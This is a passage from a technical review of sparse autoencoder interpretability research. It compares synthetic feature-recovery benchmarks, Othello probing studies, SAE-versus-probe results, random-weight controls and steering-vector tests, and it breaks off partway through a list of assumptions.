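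TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to determine the directions. The other three SAE types must therefore have failed because of their objective, their optimizer or their encoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions than the looser limits of the other types. They do not report the loss of an SAE built from the true directions, which would help show whether the objective or the optimizer caused the failures.

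The features were still hard to read after their directions had been found. By Barin-Pacela and colleagues' rule of thumb, recovering codes with 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about $2\times20\ln(160)\approx200$ dimensions, twice as many as this test has, so even a good solver that knew every direction would probably return many wrong codes. A one-pass encoder does worse still, because the dot product of an activation with an absent feature's direction has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. On a typical input, several dozen absent features would have dot products above 1.

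In a second version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs down to 3 inputs in a million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

The feature frequencies explain how an SAE can reconstruct the data well but recover few of the features. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences in these data, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The reconstruction loss weights features in proportion to how often they occur, but each feature counts equally toward recovery. An SAE that learned only the most common 43% would reconstruct the data almost as well as one that learned them all, but it would be a poor tool for a researcher who wants a complete list of features or is looking for a rare one.

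### A roomier test with a stricter threshold

BatchTopK does as well as TopK on the Linear Representation Bench, which Tang and colleagues built to test their theory. The bench has 1,000 features, each active on 1% of inputs, in 768 dimensions, and the SAEs have 16,000 latents. A feature counts as recovered only if its best match has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, which allows an angle of up to about 18 degrees.

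The last two columns of the table show the effect of feature anchoring, which ties some latents to known directions. Tang and colleagues anchored 100 features and scored only the other 900.

| SAE | Recovery | Average best match | Recovery, anchored | Average best match, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0.205 | 0% | 0.246 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 | 0% | 0.333 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 0.983 | 87.6% | 0.986 |
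| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 0.981 | 89.4% | 0.988 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 0.982 | 87.3% | 0.985 |

ReLU and JumpReLU score zero by a wide margin, with average best matches only slightly above the chance level of 0.15. But the benchmark compares the true directions with the SAE's encoder vectors instead of its atoms, and good encoder vectors usually tilt away from overlapping features. For 1,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best linear readout of a feature has a cosine of only about 0.5 with that feature's direction. An SAE with perfect atoms could therefore score zero, and these results do not prove that the ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries are wrong.

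Anchoring helps TopK and BatchTopK by only three to five percentage points, perhaps because they had little left to gain. Setting L0 too high seems to account for some of the features they missed. About ten features are active on a typical input. A TopK SAE recovered every feature with $k=32$, 94% with $k=64$, and 87% with $k=128$, which is close to the figure in the table.

The choice of threshold can greatly change the result. When Tang and colleagues halved the number of active features to about five, JumpReLU's average best match rose from 0.237 to 0.890, but its recovery rose only to 11.8%. Many of these features would probably pass the 0.8 threshold that Korznikov and colleagues used. With anchoring, the average rose to 0.970 and recovery to 74.8%.

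Another of their experiments shows why a recovery rate should be reported with its threshold. Anchored ReLU SAEs recovered 85.5% of 1,000 features, with an average best match of 0.292. If 85.5% of features had matches above 0.95, the average would be at least 0.81. The experiment must have used a much lower threshold, so its 85.5% does not contradict the 0% in the table.

### Why the two tests disagree

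BatchTopK recovered 0.1% of the features in one test and 85% in the other. The thresholds cannot explain this gap, because BatchTopK did better under the stricter one. The tests differ far more in how crowded they are. In the table below, interference is $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is roughly the size of a false reading relative to a true one when $k$ features are active in $n$ dimensions. The third column describes *SynthSAEBench*.

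| | Korznikov and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | *SynthSAEBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 3,200 | 1,000 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 | 768 |
| Features per dimension | 32 | 1.3 | 21 |
| Average number active | 20 | 10 | 34 |
| Latents | 3,200 | 16,000 | 4,096 |
| Interference | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Average best match by chance | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A false reading is about four times as large in the first test as in the second. The SAEs in the second test also had 16 latents for every feature, and recovery does not penalise spare latents. BatchTopK can therefore find true directions under easy conditions, but its failure in the first test shows that it does not always do so when features are crowded.

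Tang and colleagues tried to vary how crowded the features were by capping the largest cosine between two feature directions at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. Recovery hardly changed. But the largest cosine among 1,000 random directions in 768 dimensions is only about 0.17, so the two looser caps would rarely have made a difference. Adding features or removing dimensions would be a stronger test.

JumpReLU recovered no features on the less crowded benchmark but did about as well as BatchTopK on the more crowded *SynthSAEBench*, so crowding does not explain its results. *SynthSAEBench* tuned three JumpReLU settings for synthetic data (the starting threshold, the size of the initial weights and a smoothing setting) and automatically adjusted its penalty to reach the intended L0. A score of zero for JumpReLU may therefore reflect its settings more than its design.

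### Adding hierarchy and correlation

Features in the two smaller tests occur independently, unlike the features of real text. *SynthSAEBench* adds two kinds of dependence. To create correlations, it draws a random number for each feature from a joint distribution in which some of the numbers tend to be high together. A feature activates when its number exceeds its threshold, which sets how often the feature occurs.

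The benchmark arranges 10,880 of its 16,384 features into 128 trees to create a hierarchy. Each parent has four children, and each tree has three levels below its root. A child can be active only when its parent is, and its strength rises with its parent's. Two children of the same parent are never active together. If sport were a root, for example, racket sports could be one of its children, with tennis and badminton as grandchildren that are never active together.

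The researchers trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They chose a width below the number of features because they expect the same to be true of SAEs on language models. They used two main scores:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each atom with a different true direction, choosing the pairs that maximise total similarity, and averages their absolute cosines.
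- F1 measures whether a latent is active on the same inputs as its best-matching feature. It is 1 for a latent that never misses the feature and never responds without it.

No type of SAE came close to perfect on both. Matryoshka SAEs scored best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained on labeled data of the same kind, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. A probe applies one linear function and one threshold, much as a JumpReLU latent does, so a one-pass encoder could read these features well. The SAEs must therefore have learned worse vectors or thresholds than their encoders allow.

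Width may be a large part of the reason, because narrow SAEs tend to hedge. An SAE could still score perfectly in principle by having one latent for each of 4,096 true features. The paper treats hedging as the problem to solve, since researchers cannot avoid narrow SAEs on real models. That is a fair choice for a benchmark, but it means the shortfall from a perfect score combines the effects of width, hierarchy, correlation and crowding.

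MCC and F1 can also move in opposite directions. When feature strengths varied more, MCC rose for every type of SAE and F1 fell. Occasional strong activations make a direction easier to find, but weak ones are hard to tell from interference.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on this benchmark and got a different ranking. With 100 latents active, TopK's average best match was 0.825, BatchTopK and JumpReLU reached about 0.49 and 0.50, and Matryoshka scored lowest, at 0.375. They reused the settings from their small test, whereas the original researchers tuned some types of SAE for the benchmark and gave Matryoshka a special loss to revive its dead latents. The average best match also lets several vectors share a match, unlike MCC. The original study did not include plain TopK, so we can't tell from the two sets of results which type is best.

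### Better reconstruction, worse features

Better inference does not always bring an SAE closer to the true features. Matching-pursuit SAEs, one of the five types in *SynthSAEBench*, have no separate encoder. They choose a code in $k$ steps, each time finding the atom with the largest dot product with what remains of the activation and subtracting that atom's contribution. This is more flexible than a single matrix multiplication. These SAEs reconstructed the activations best of the five types, but had poor MCC and F1.

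The researchers then varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and most SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, but their MCC and F1 fell.

A rough calculation shows how this is possible. Even if all 4,096 atoms were random, one of them would usually point somewhat towards what remained of the activation. Subtracting the component along the best-aligned atom removes about 1.7% of the remainder's squared length in 768 dimensions, and about 5% in 256. These reductions add up over 25 steps, even if no atom matches a feature. The paper concludes that the method exploits accidental overlaps between features.

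Barin-Pacela and colleagues, by contrast, found that classical dictionary learning, which also refines its codes step by step, recovered more features than SAEs did. The results may differ because matching pursuit commits to one atom at a time, while their method adjusts all the latents together. The data may also matter, since their features had no hierarchy. Either way, a lower reconstruction error is not evidence that a method has found better features.

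### Testing the usual metrics against known features

Researchers who work on real models cannot calculate MCC, so they rely on substitutes. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the synthetic features to check three of these substitutes, all from the standard evaluation suite SAEBench:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents and measures how well it predicts a concept.
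- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents most closely tied to one class, such as a profession. It then checks that a probe for that class gets worse while probes for similar classes do not.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on data where two concepts always coincide. It then switches off the latents for the unwanted concept and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

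Chanin built synthetic versions of the three tests and applied them to 35 SAEs, seven of each type in *SynthSAEBench*. The panel also included deliberately damaged SAEs and an oracle with 4,096 true directions and perfect codes. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and MCC for features that the SAEs had room to learn. A useful metric should have a clearly positive correlation.

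| Metric | Latents used | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, but it stopped distinguishing between SAEs long before they were perfect. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 99% on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Ghosh and colleagues found sparse probing similarly insensitive on Gemma-2-2B.

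TPP did not correlate with MCC at its usual setting of ten latents, and it correlated negatively with F1 at every setting in the table. SCR looked reasonable with ten latents, but it ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse. On a real model, Gemma-2-2B, scores on both metrics with 500 latents fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

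Some apparent failures of SAEs could therefore be failures of measurement. However, synthetic benchmarks of this kind can't test two other common metrics, which need real text or a real language model. SCR's correlation with MCC also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 at the usual setting when Chanin changed the synthetic data, so the exact figures may not hold for language models.

### Matching atoms that never become active

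Cosine similarity can also give an SAE credit for features that it cannot detect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this on a very small network that had to store 32 features in 8 dimensions. The network learned its own feature directions during training, representing 22 features and dropping the other 10. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and matched each represented feature to the atom with the highest absolute cosine similarity. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times and recorded whether the matching latent ever became active.

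In an SAE with $k=4$, the latents for 2 of the 22 features never did, although their cosines were above 0.999. In a worse SAE with $k=13$, this happened for 17 of the 22. The abstract's figure of "up to 77%" comes from these 17 pairs. The abstract describes them as features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90, but only one of them did, and the other 16 were poor matches to begin with.

When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control of randomness, the better SAE again had 2 inactive matches out of 22. The worse SAE now had 18 matches above 0.90 (82% of features), of which 3 were inactive. In the original runs, only about 11% of features passed that threshold in such SAEs. Because the results changed so much between runs, we can learn little from the worse SAE's rates about how common the problem is.

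The two cases in the better SAE arose because the network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions, as if tennis pointed straight up and French straight down. An atom that points up has a cosine of 1 with tennis and −1 with French. Its absolute cosine is 1 with both, so both features count as found in the score. But latents in this SAE cannot be negative, so the atom's latent is active for tennis and zero for French. The atom can still be useful for steering, because subtracting it from the activation moves the result towards French.

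A score that keeps the sign of the cosine, such as the one Korznikov and colleagues used, would avoid this error. The MCC in *SynthSAEBench* ignores the sign but uses each atom only once, and F1 would expose a latent that was silent when it should be active. Nearly opposite directions are very unlikely among random vectors in 768 dimensions. The problem is more plausible in trained networks, which may use opposite directions to save space. Bal looked for it in a published SAE for GPT-2, but only 7 of 83 concepts had a latent that matched closely enough to test, and one of those 7 latents was inactive.

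### Whether invented activations resemble real ones

The main objection to all of these benchmarks is that their designers invented the data. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how often they occur or how strongly they overlap. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own test, calling TopK's advantage an artifact of the simple setup because it did not carry over when they compared SAEs with random controls on language models.

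*SynthSAEBench* answers the objection by pointing to patterns that researchers had already seen in language models and that reappear in its data:

- Matryoshka SAEs have good features but reconstruct poorly, and matching-pursuit SAEs do the reverse.
- Supervised probes detect features better than single latents do.
- Raising L0 helps latents catch more occurrences of a feature but produces more false alarms.
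- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

This is reasonable evidence that the benchmark can help engineers choose between designs, but weaker evidence about why SAEs fall short on language models. The benchmark shows that hierarchy, correlation and crowding are enough to produce these patterns when every feature is a direction, but features that lie on curves might produce some of them too. For example, a probe trained with labels could still beat any single latent at detecting a day of the week on a circle. The paper's claim that the bottleneck is in SAEs and their training, "not in the representation hypothesis", holds for the synthetic data but goes too far for language models, where both the SAEs and the hypothesis could be at fault.

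Dead latents show how a benchmark can leave out something important. Some networks have activations with a large constant part, because a few of their dimensions take nearly the same large value on every input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* measures this by $\gamma$, the length of the average activation divided by the typical size of the variation around it. At the start of training, a latent whose encoder vector points away from the average can have a negative reading on every input. The predicted share of such latents is

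$$P(\text{dead})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 activations. At $\gamma=1$ almost no latents are dead for this reason. At $\gamma=15$, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3, 39% are, and competition between latents in a TopK SAE kills many more.

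Synthetic activations reproduced this pattern when the researchers added a constant offset. The offset in *SynthSAEBench* has a length of only 0.5, while the activations have an average length of 28, so an SAE could do well on that benchmark and still have most of its latents die on AlphaFold3. Subtracting the average activation before training cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Other differences between synthetic and real activations may be harder to notice, and *SynthSAEBench* lists such "unknown unknowns" as its most important limitation.

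The same paper suggests making synthetic data more informative about the hypothesis itself by building several benchmarks that assume different kinds of representation, including features that lie on curved surfaces. Researchers could then compare how SAEs train on each benchmark with how they train on a language model. A pattern that appeared in the language model and in only one kind of synthetic data would be evidence about how the model represents its features.

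## Checks on real models: supervised probes and random controls

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers compare SAEs with two kinds of reference. A supervised reference, usually a probe trained with labels, shows how well a known concept can be read from a layer. A random control keeps part of the SAE, or the whole network, at random values and shows what score is possible with little or no learning. An SAE that falls far short of a probe has probably missed something. If an SAE barely beats a random control, its score may be an artifact of the metric.

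A supervised reference can also mislead, if its labels describe a property that the network doesn't use. This happened with the board game Othello.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a line between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games, given only as lists of moves. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether the network represented the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

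Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than their 27–29% error on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which had an extra layer and a ReLU, were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, but on about 25% in the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form". They also edited activations until the non-linear probe reported a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

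In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels for linear probes on the same network to "mine" (belonging to the current player), "yours" and empty. This raised the probes' accuracy from at most 75% to 99%.

Some algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For one square, let $m$ be 1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for empty. Let $s$ be 1 when black is the current player and −1 when white is. If $c$ is 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square, then

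$$c = m\,s = |m+s| - 1 .$$

Suppose the activation stores both $m$ and $s$ as directions. A disc is black when $(m,s)$ is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, and white when it is $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$. Both pairs have the same midpoint, so no linear function can be high for both black cases and low for both white ones. But $|m+s|$ is 2 for black and 0 for white, and an absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, so a probe with one extra layer can compute the colour exactly.

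The 75% also makes sense. Always answering "empty" would be right on about 53% of squares. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or about 76%. The linear colour probes had apparently learned which squares were occupied and little else. Li and colleagues point out that occupancy is a linear function of the moves played, which helps to explain why a random network scored almost as well. (Nanda and colleagues report only 34–37% accuracy for linear probes on a random network. That is less than always answering "empty" would score, so the earlier baseline is probably the fairer one.)

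The choice of labels was therefore the condition that failed. The network had enough information about the board in linear form, and the probes could learn to read it. Li and colleagues were right that this network has no direction for "black" on a given square, but they wrongly drew a conclusion about the board from a failure with colours. Nanda and colleagues say their results do not contradict the earlier ones, but they warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are natural features for predicting legal moves, because the rule is the same for both players.

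Without other evidence for the new labels, relabelling features could rescue the linear representation hypothesis from any failure. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the square of the distance between two objects. This is a non-linear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. In Othello, other evidence supports the new labels, "mine" and "yours". Adding a vector for one of these labels to the activations changed the predicted moves as intended, with an average of 0.10 wrong moves per position, compared with 0.12 for the earlier non-linear edits and 2.7 for no edit. Some of the network's attention heads also attend only to one player's moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found evidence that seven language models trained on the game also represent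 the board.

### SAEs and features that researchers can name

Board games also provide a partial answer key for SAEs. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on networks that had learned from chess and Othello transcripts. They scored the SAEs on board properties that a good dictionary should contain, such as "there is a knight on F3".

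If linear probes can read almost every square and an SAE has no latent for one of them, the missing latent is hardly evidence against linear accessibility. Training may not have failed either, because board features are not very sparse. After 30 moves of Othello, 34 discs are on the board. A dictionary with one "mine" and one "yours" atom for each square would have 128 atoms, 34 of them active. All 128 directions could fit into the 512 dimensions of Li and colleagues' network without superposition, which would make them easy for linear probes to read. But an SAE with an L0 of 20 could not give every disc its own latent, and it could lower its loss by learning common groups of discs instead. In that case the features would still be directions, but the SAE's assumption that they are sparse would be wrong.

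For language models, researchers have to choose a narrow task whose relevant properties they can list. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) proposes using labels to build a dictionary for such a task, then comparing SAEs against it. It tests this on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". The supervised dictionary approximated the relevant activations well and allowed precise edits. The SAEs contained interpretable features for the task but were less successful at controlling the model. Since fixed vectors for the listed properties worked, a lack of suitable directions is unlikely to explain the SAEs' weaker results on this task.

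Supervised dictionaries have a weakness of their own, which is easy to see in the simplest way of making one. Take the average activation on tennis texts and subtract the average on other texts. If tennis and French both have strength 1 when present, and no other feature is correlated with tennis, the result is

$$\mathbf{f}_T + (p-q)\,\mathbf{f}_F ,$$

where $p$ is the share of tennis texts that are in French and $q$ is the share of other texts that are. With $p=0.6$, $q=0.1$ and perpendicular directions, the vector is 27 degrees away from the true tennis direction. Researchers can avoid this particular error by balancing the examples, but only for properties they have thought of.

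### The gap between SAEs and probes

Probes cover a wider range of properties than hand-built dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B and public SAEs for that model. Each SAE probe classified examples using the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) and four other standard classifiers, all on the raw activations.

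With many SAE settings to try, some will beat the baseline on a given test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each task on separate validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. When training data were plentiful, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no advantage on average when examples were few, when one class was rare or when many labels were wrong.

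An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes on a single data set, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Their own SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of data sets when they used only the last token of each text, and on 19.6% when they used each latent's maximum over all the tokens. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baseline was also given a good way to use all the tokens, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from comparing the SAE probes with a weak baseline.

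One SAE latent shows how hard it can be to tell what failed in a single case. It identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC (the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all. The network may have one direction for living rooms in every language, which the SAE split up. Or it may represent the English phrase separately, in which case the latent is correct and the label "living room" was too broad. Logistic regression often generalized better than SAE probes when the test prompts changed. This is some evidence for a shared direction, but a probe can also combine an English feature with others that work in both languages.

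In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar gap in detecting prompts with harmful intent. They tested their probes on prompts from new sources, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous text. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B's activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on the new ones. No single SAE latent could fit even the training set. About 20 latents could fit it, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

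Smith and colleagues offer two main explanations for this result. The model may have no basic feature for harmful intent, with the SAE working as intended and the probe combining many other features. Or the SAE may have failed to learn a feature that does exist.

A small example shows how the probe could succeed under the first reading. Let $a_D$ be 1 if a prompt has dangerous content and $a_Q$ be 1 if it only asks the model to transform a quoted text. Suppose researchers label a prompt harmful when it has dangerous content and is not a quotation task. The linear rule $a_D-a_Q>½$ classifies all four combinations correctly. A perfect SAE would have latents for danger and quotation but none for harmful intent, and neither latent alone would be a good detector of harmful prompts.

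But two latents would be enough in this example, and they would also work on new prompts. That did not happen with the real SAEs, even with far more latents. Either harmful intent depends on its components in a more complicated way, or the SAE's latents do not represent the components cleanly.

Another measurement is evidence against the SAEs whether or not harmful intent is a feature. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of its latents, which removes the limit on how many latents a probe can use. With a perfect SAE, these probes would have done as well as probes on the raw activations. Their AUC was only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on new ones. The probe on raw activations ranked fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of new prompts wrongly, and the probe on reconstructions about one in 20. The SAE had therefore discarded information that a linear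 probe could use. This may have been the harmful-intent feature, parts of several other features, or the linearly readable part of something that is not a direction.

Both teams doubt that a probe on SAE latents should outperform an ordinary probe, even if the SAE is perfect. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage, and Smith and colleagues write that they became less sure of their original prediction. In the harmful-intent study, the SAE also helped the linear probe it was compared with. The team learned from one latent that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they removed this and other clues before training the linear probe. Slightly worse performance than a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has the wrong features. The information missing from the SAE's reconstructions is better evidence,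 because it does not depend on what kind of classifier one expects to generalise.

### What a working probe shows

If a probe works on new inputs, a linear function can predict the property from those activations. The inputs have to be new because, in 512 dimensions, a linear function can usually fit any yes-or-no labels, even random ones, on up to 513 examples. Success on new inputs still does not show that the property has its own direction, as the example of dangerous and quoted text shows.

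A working probe doesn't show how the network uses the property. Late in a game, a network trained on Othello often identifies all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has a simpler way of finding moves when few squares are empty. But changing the board vectors still changes its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use its representation of the board as well.

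Interventions are stronger evidence of use, but they can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from earlier work in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that the model did not normally use. In a two-dimensional version, the first coordinate is 1 for tennis texts and −1 for others, but later layers do not use it. The second is always 0 in practice, but later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher finds that the direction $(1,1)$ predicts tennis and replaces a non-tennis activation's component along it with the component from a tennis text. The activation changes from $(-1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, although that coordinate never carried information about tennis. An intervention can also miss a feature that the network uses, since removing the feature may have no effect if a second pathway carries the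 same information.

### SAEs with random parts

Probes give an idea of the score that an SAE should be able to reach. Korznikov and colleagues asked how high a score is possible when most of an SAE's features cannot be right. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B alongside three controls:

- In the frozen decoder, the atoms stay at their random starting directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
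- In the soft-frozen decoder, each atom can move, but its cosine with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, the vectors that determine when each latent activates stay random, while the thresholds and the atoms learn.

They report that the controls match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score measures how well short descriptions predict the latents' activity, and probing uses only the most relevant latent. The editing test swaps latents to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak. Its score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

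Each of these comparisons uses the control that did best on that metric. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
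| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single control matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does badly on editing, and the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. In 30 comparisons with controls across both models, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the non-significant results are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

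Some of the ties on editing also mean little. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave the target fact unchanged while preserving all the others. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Neither did noticeably better than no edit, so the results at this layer aren't evidence of how well the test separates good dictionaries from bad ones.

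The controls are also only partly random. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder is still trained, and it determines when each latent activates, which is what the probing and interpretability tests measure. Freezing the encoder is therefore a better test of those metrics. The frozen-encoder control scored 0.64 on probing, where guessing would score 0.50, and about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues attribute high probing scores partly to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

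The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than it may seem. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random atom has practically no chance of starting within 37 degrees of any given feature direction. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must do well without learning meaningful directions. But suppose an atom starts at $\mathbf{r}$, perpendicular to a feature direction $\mathbf{f}$. It may move to

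$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{f},$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random atom in 2,304 dimensions. That is a substantial amount of learning, although the atom would fail a recovery threshold of 0.8.

Their own test of stricter limits fits this explanation. With atoms frozen at uniformly random directions, explained variance was 0.43 and the editing score was 0.56. Letting the atoms move by up to 18 degrees raised these to 0.69 and 0.68, and 37 degrees raised them to 0.79 and 0.73. Most of the improvement therefore came within the first 18 degrees, which is enough for an atom that starts orthogonal to a feature to reach a cosine of 0.31 with it. The soft-frozen control shows that an SAE can do well on these metrics with mostly random atoms, but not that it can do so without learning anything about the features.

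Even this weaker conclusion undermines the usual evidence that SAEs find true features, because a dictionary can pass the tests even when every atom is far from its target. It also suggests that ordinary training may stop near such a solution. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most atoms had barely moved, and ended at 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general.

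### Networks with random weights

A random network, unlike a random SAE, tests whether a metric depends on what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Some versions replaced every weight with random noise of the same average size and spread, and others used the model's weights from before training. Another control kept the trained model but gave it a new random vector for each token, so a repeated word had a different input each time.

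In the largest model, short descriptions of latents were about as accurate for the randomised networks as for the trained one, and reconstruction scores were often similar. With fresh noise for each token, the descriptions did little better than chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. This agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and others that interpretability scores distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

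The control with fresh noise suggests that the good scores come from information about which word is present. A random network still turns each word into the same vector every time, and later layers preserve much of that information. Each position in a text has only one current word, so the activations contain a sparse code for words before any training. An SAE can learn an atom for the word "tennis", and the description "the word tennis" will predict the latent's activity very well. This latent reflects a direction that exists in the random network, so it is not an error, but it is no evidence that the network has learned a concept of tennis that also covers "Wimbledon" and "backhand". Heap and colleagues also consider whether random networks add sparse structure of their own, and they do not settle which mechanism is responsible.

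They did find a measure that separates trained from randomised networks, which is how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. In trained networks this spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In randomised networks, most latents' activity remained concentrated on one or a few tokens.

Other tests distinguish trained networks from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to extract much more structure from a trained chess network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that language may differ from chess because concepts in language are rare in a way that a random network can preserve, while useful chess concepts need not be rare. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents recur across training runs far less often when GPT-2 has random weights. The problem therefore lies with particular metrics,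 above all the average accuracy of descriptions, and not with every measure of an SAE.

### Looking for steering vectors in an SAE

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, a 2026 conference paper, Shukla used SAEs to test the linear representation hypothesis itself. If a steering vector that makes a model write about tennis encodes the concept of tennis, breaking it down with an SAE should reveal the tennis latent. Shukla tested this on 950 concepts, with four ways of making steering vectors and five layers of the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. In every combination of method and layer, the matching latent was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, which was not significantly better than chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most but were nearly perpendicular to the atoms for their concepts.

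A rate of 0.4% is fewer than four concepts in 950. If the SAE had 16,384 latents, a common size, random choice would put the right latent in the top 20 for about one concept. The failure is thus nearly complete, and noise alone is not a plausible explanation. But the prediction follows from the hypothesis only with several further assumptions:

1. The steering vector points along the concept's direction.
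2. The SAE has an atom for the concept, close to that direction.
3. The label that links the concept to a latent is correct.
4. The method that breaks down the steering vector gives that latent a high rank.

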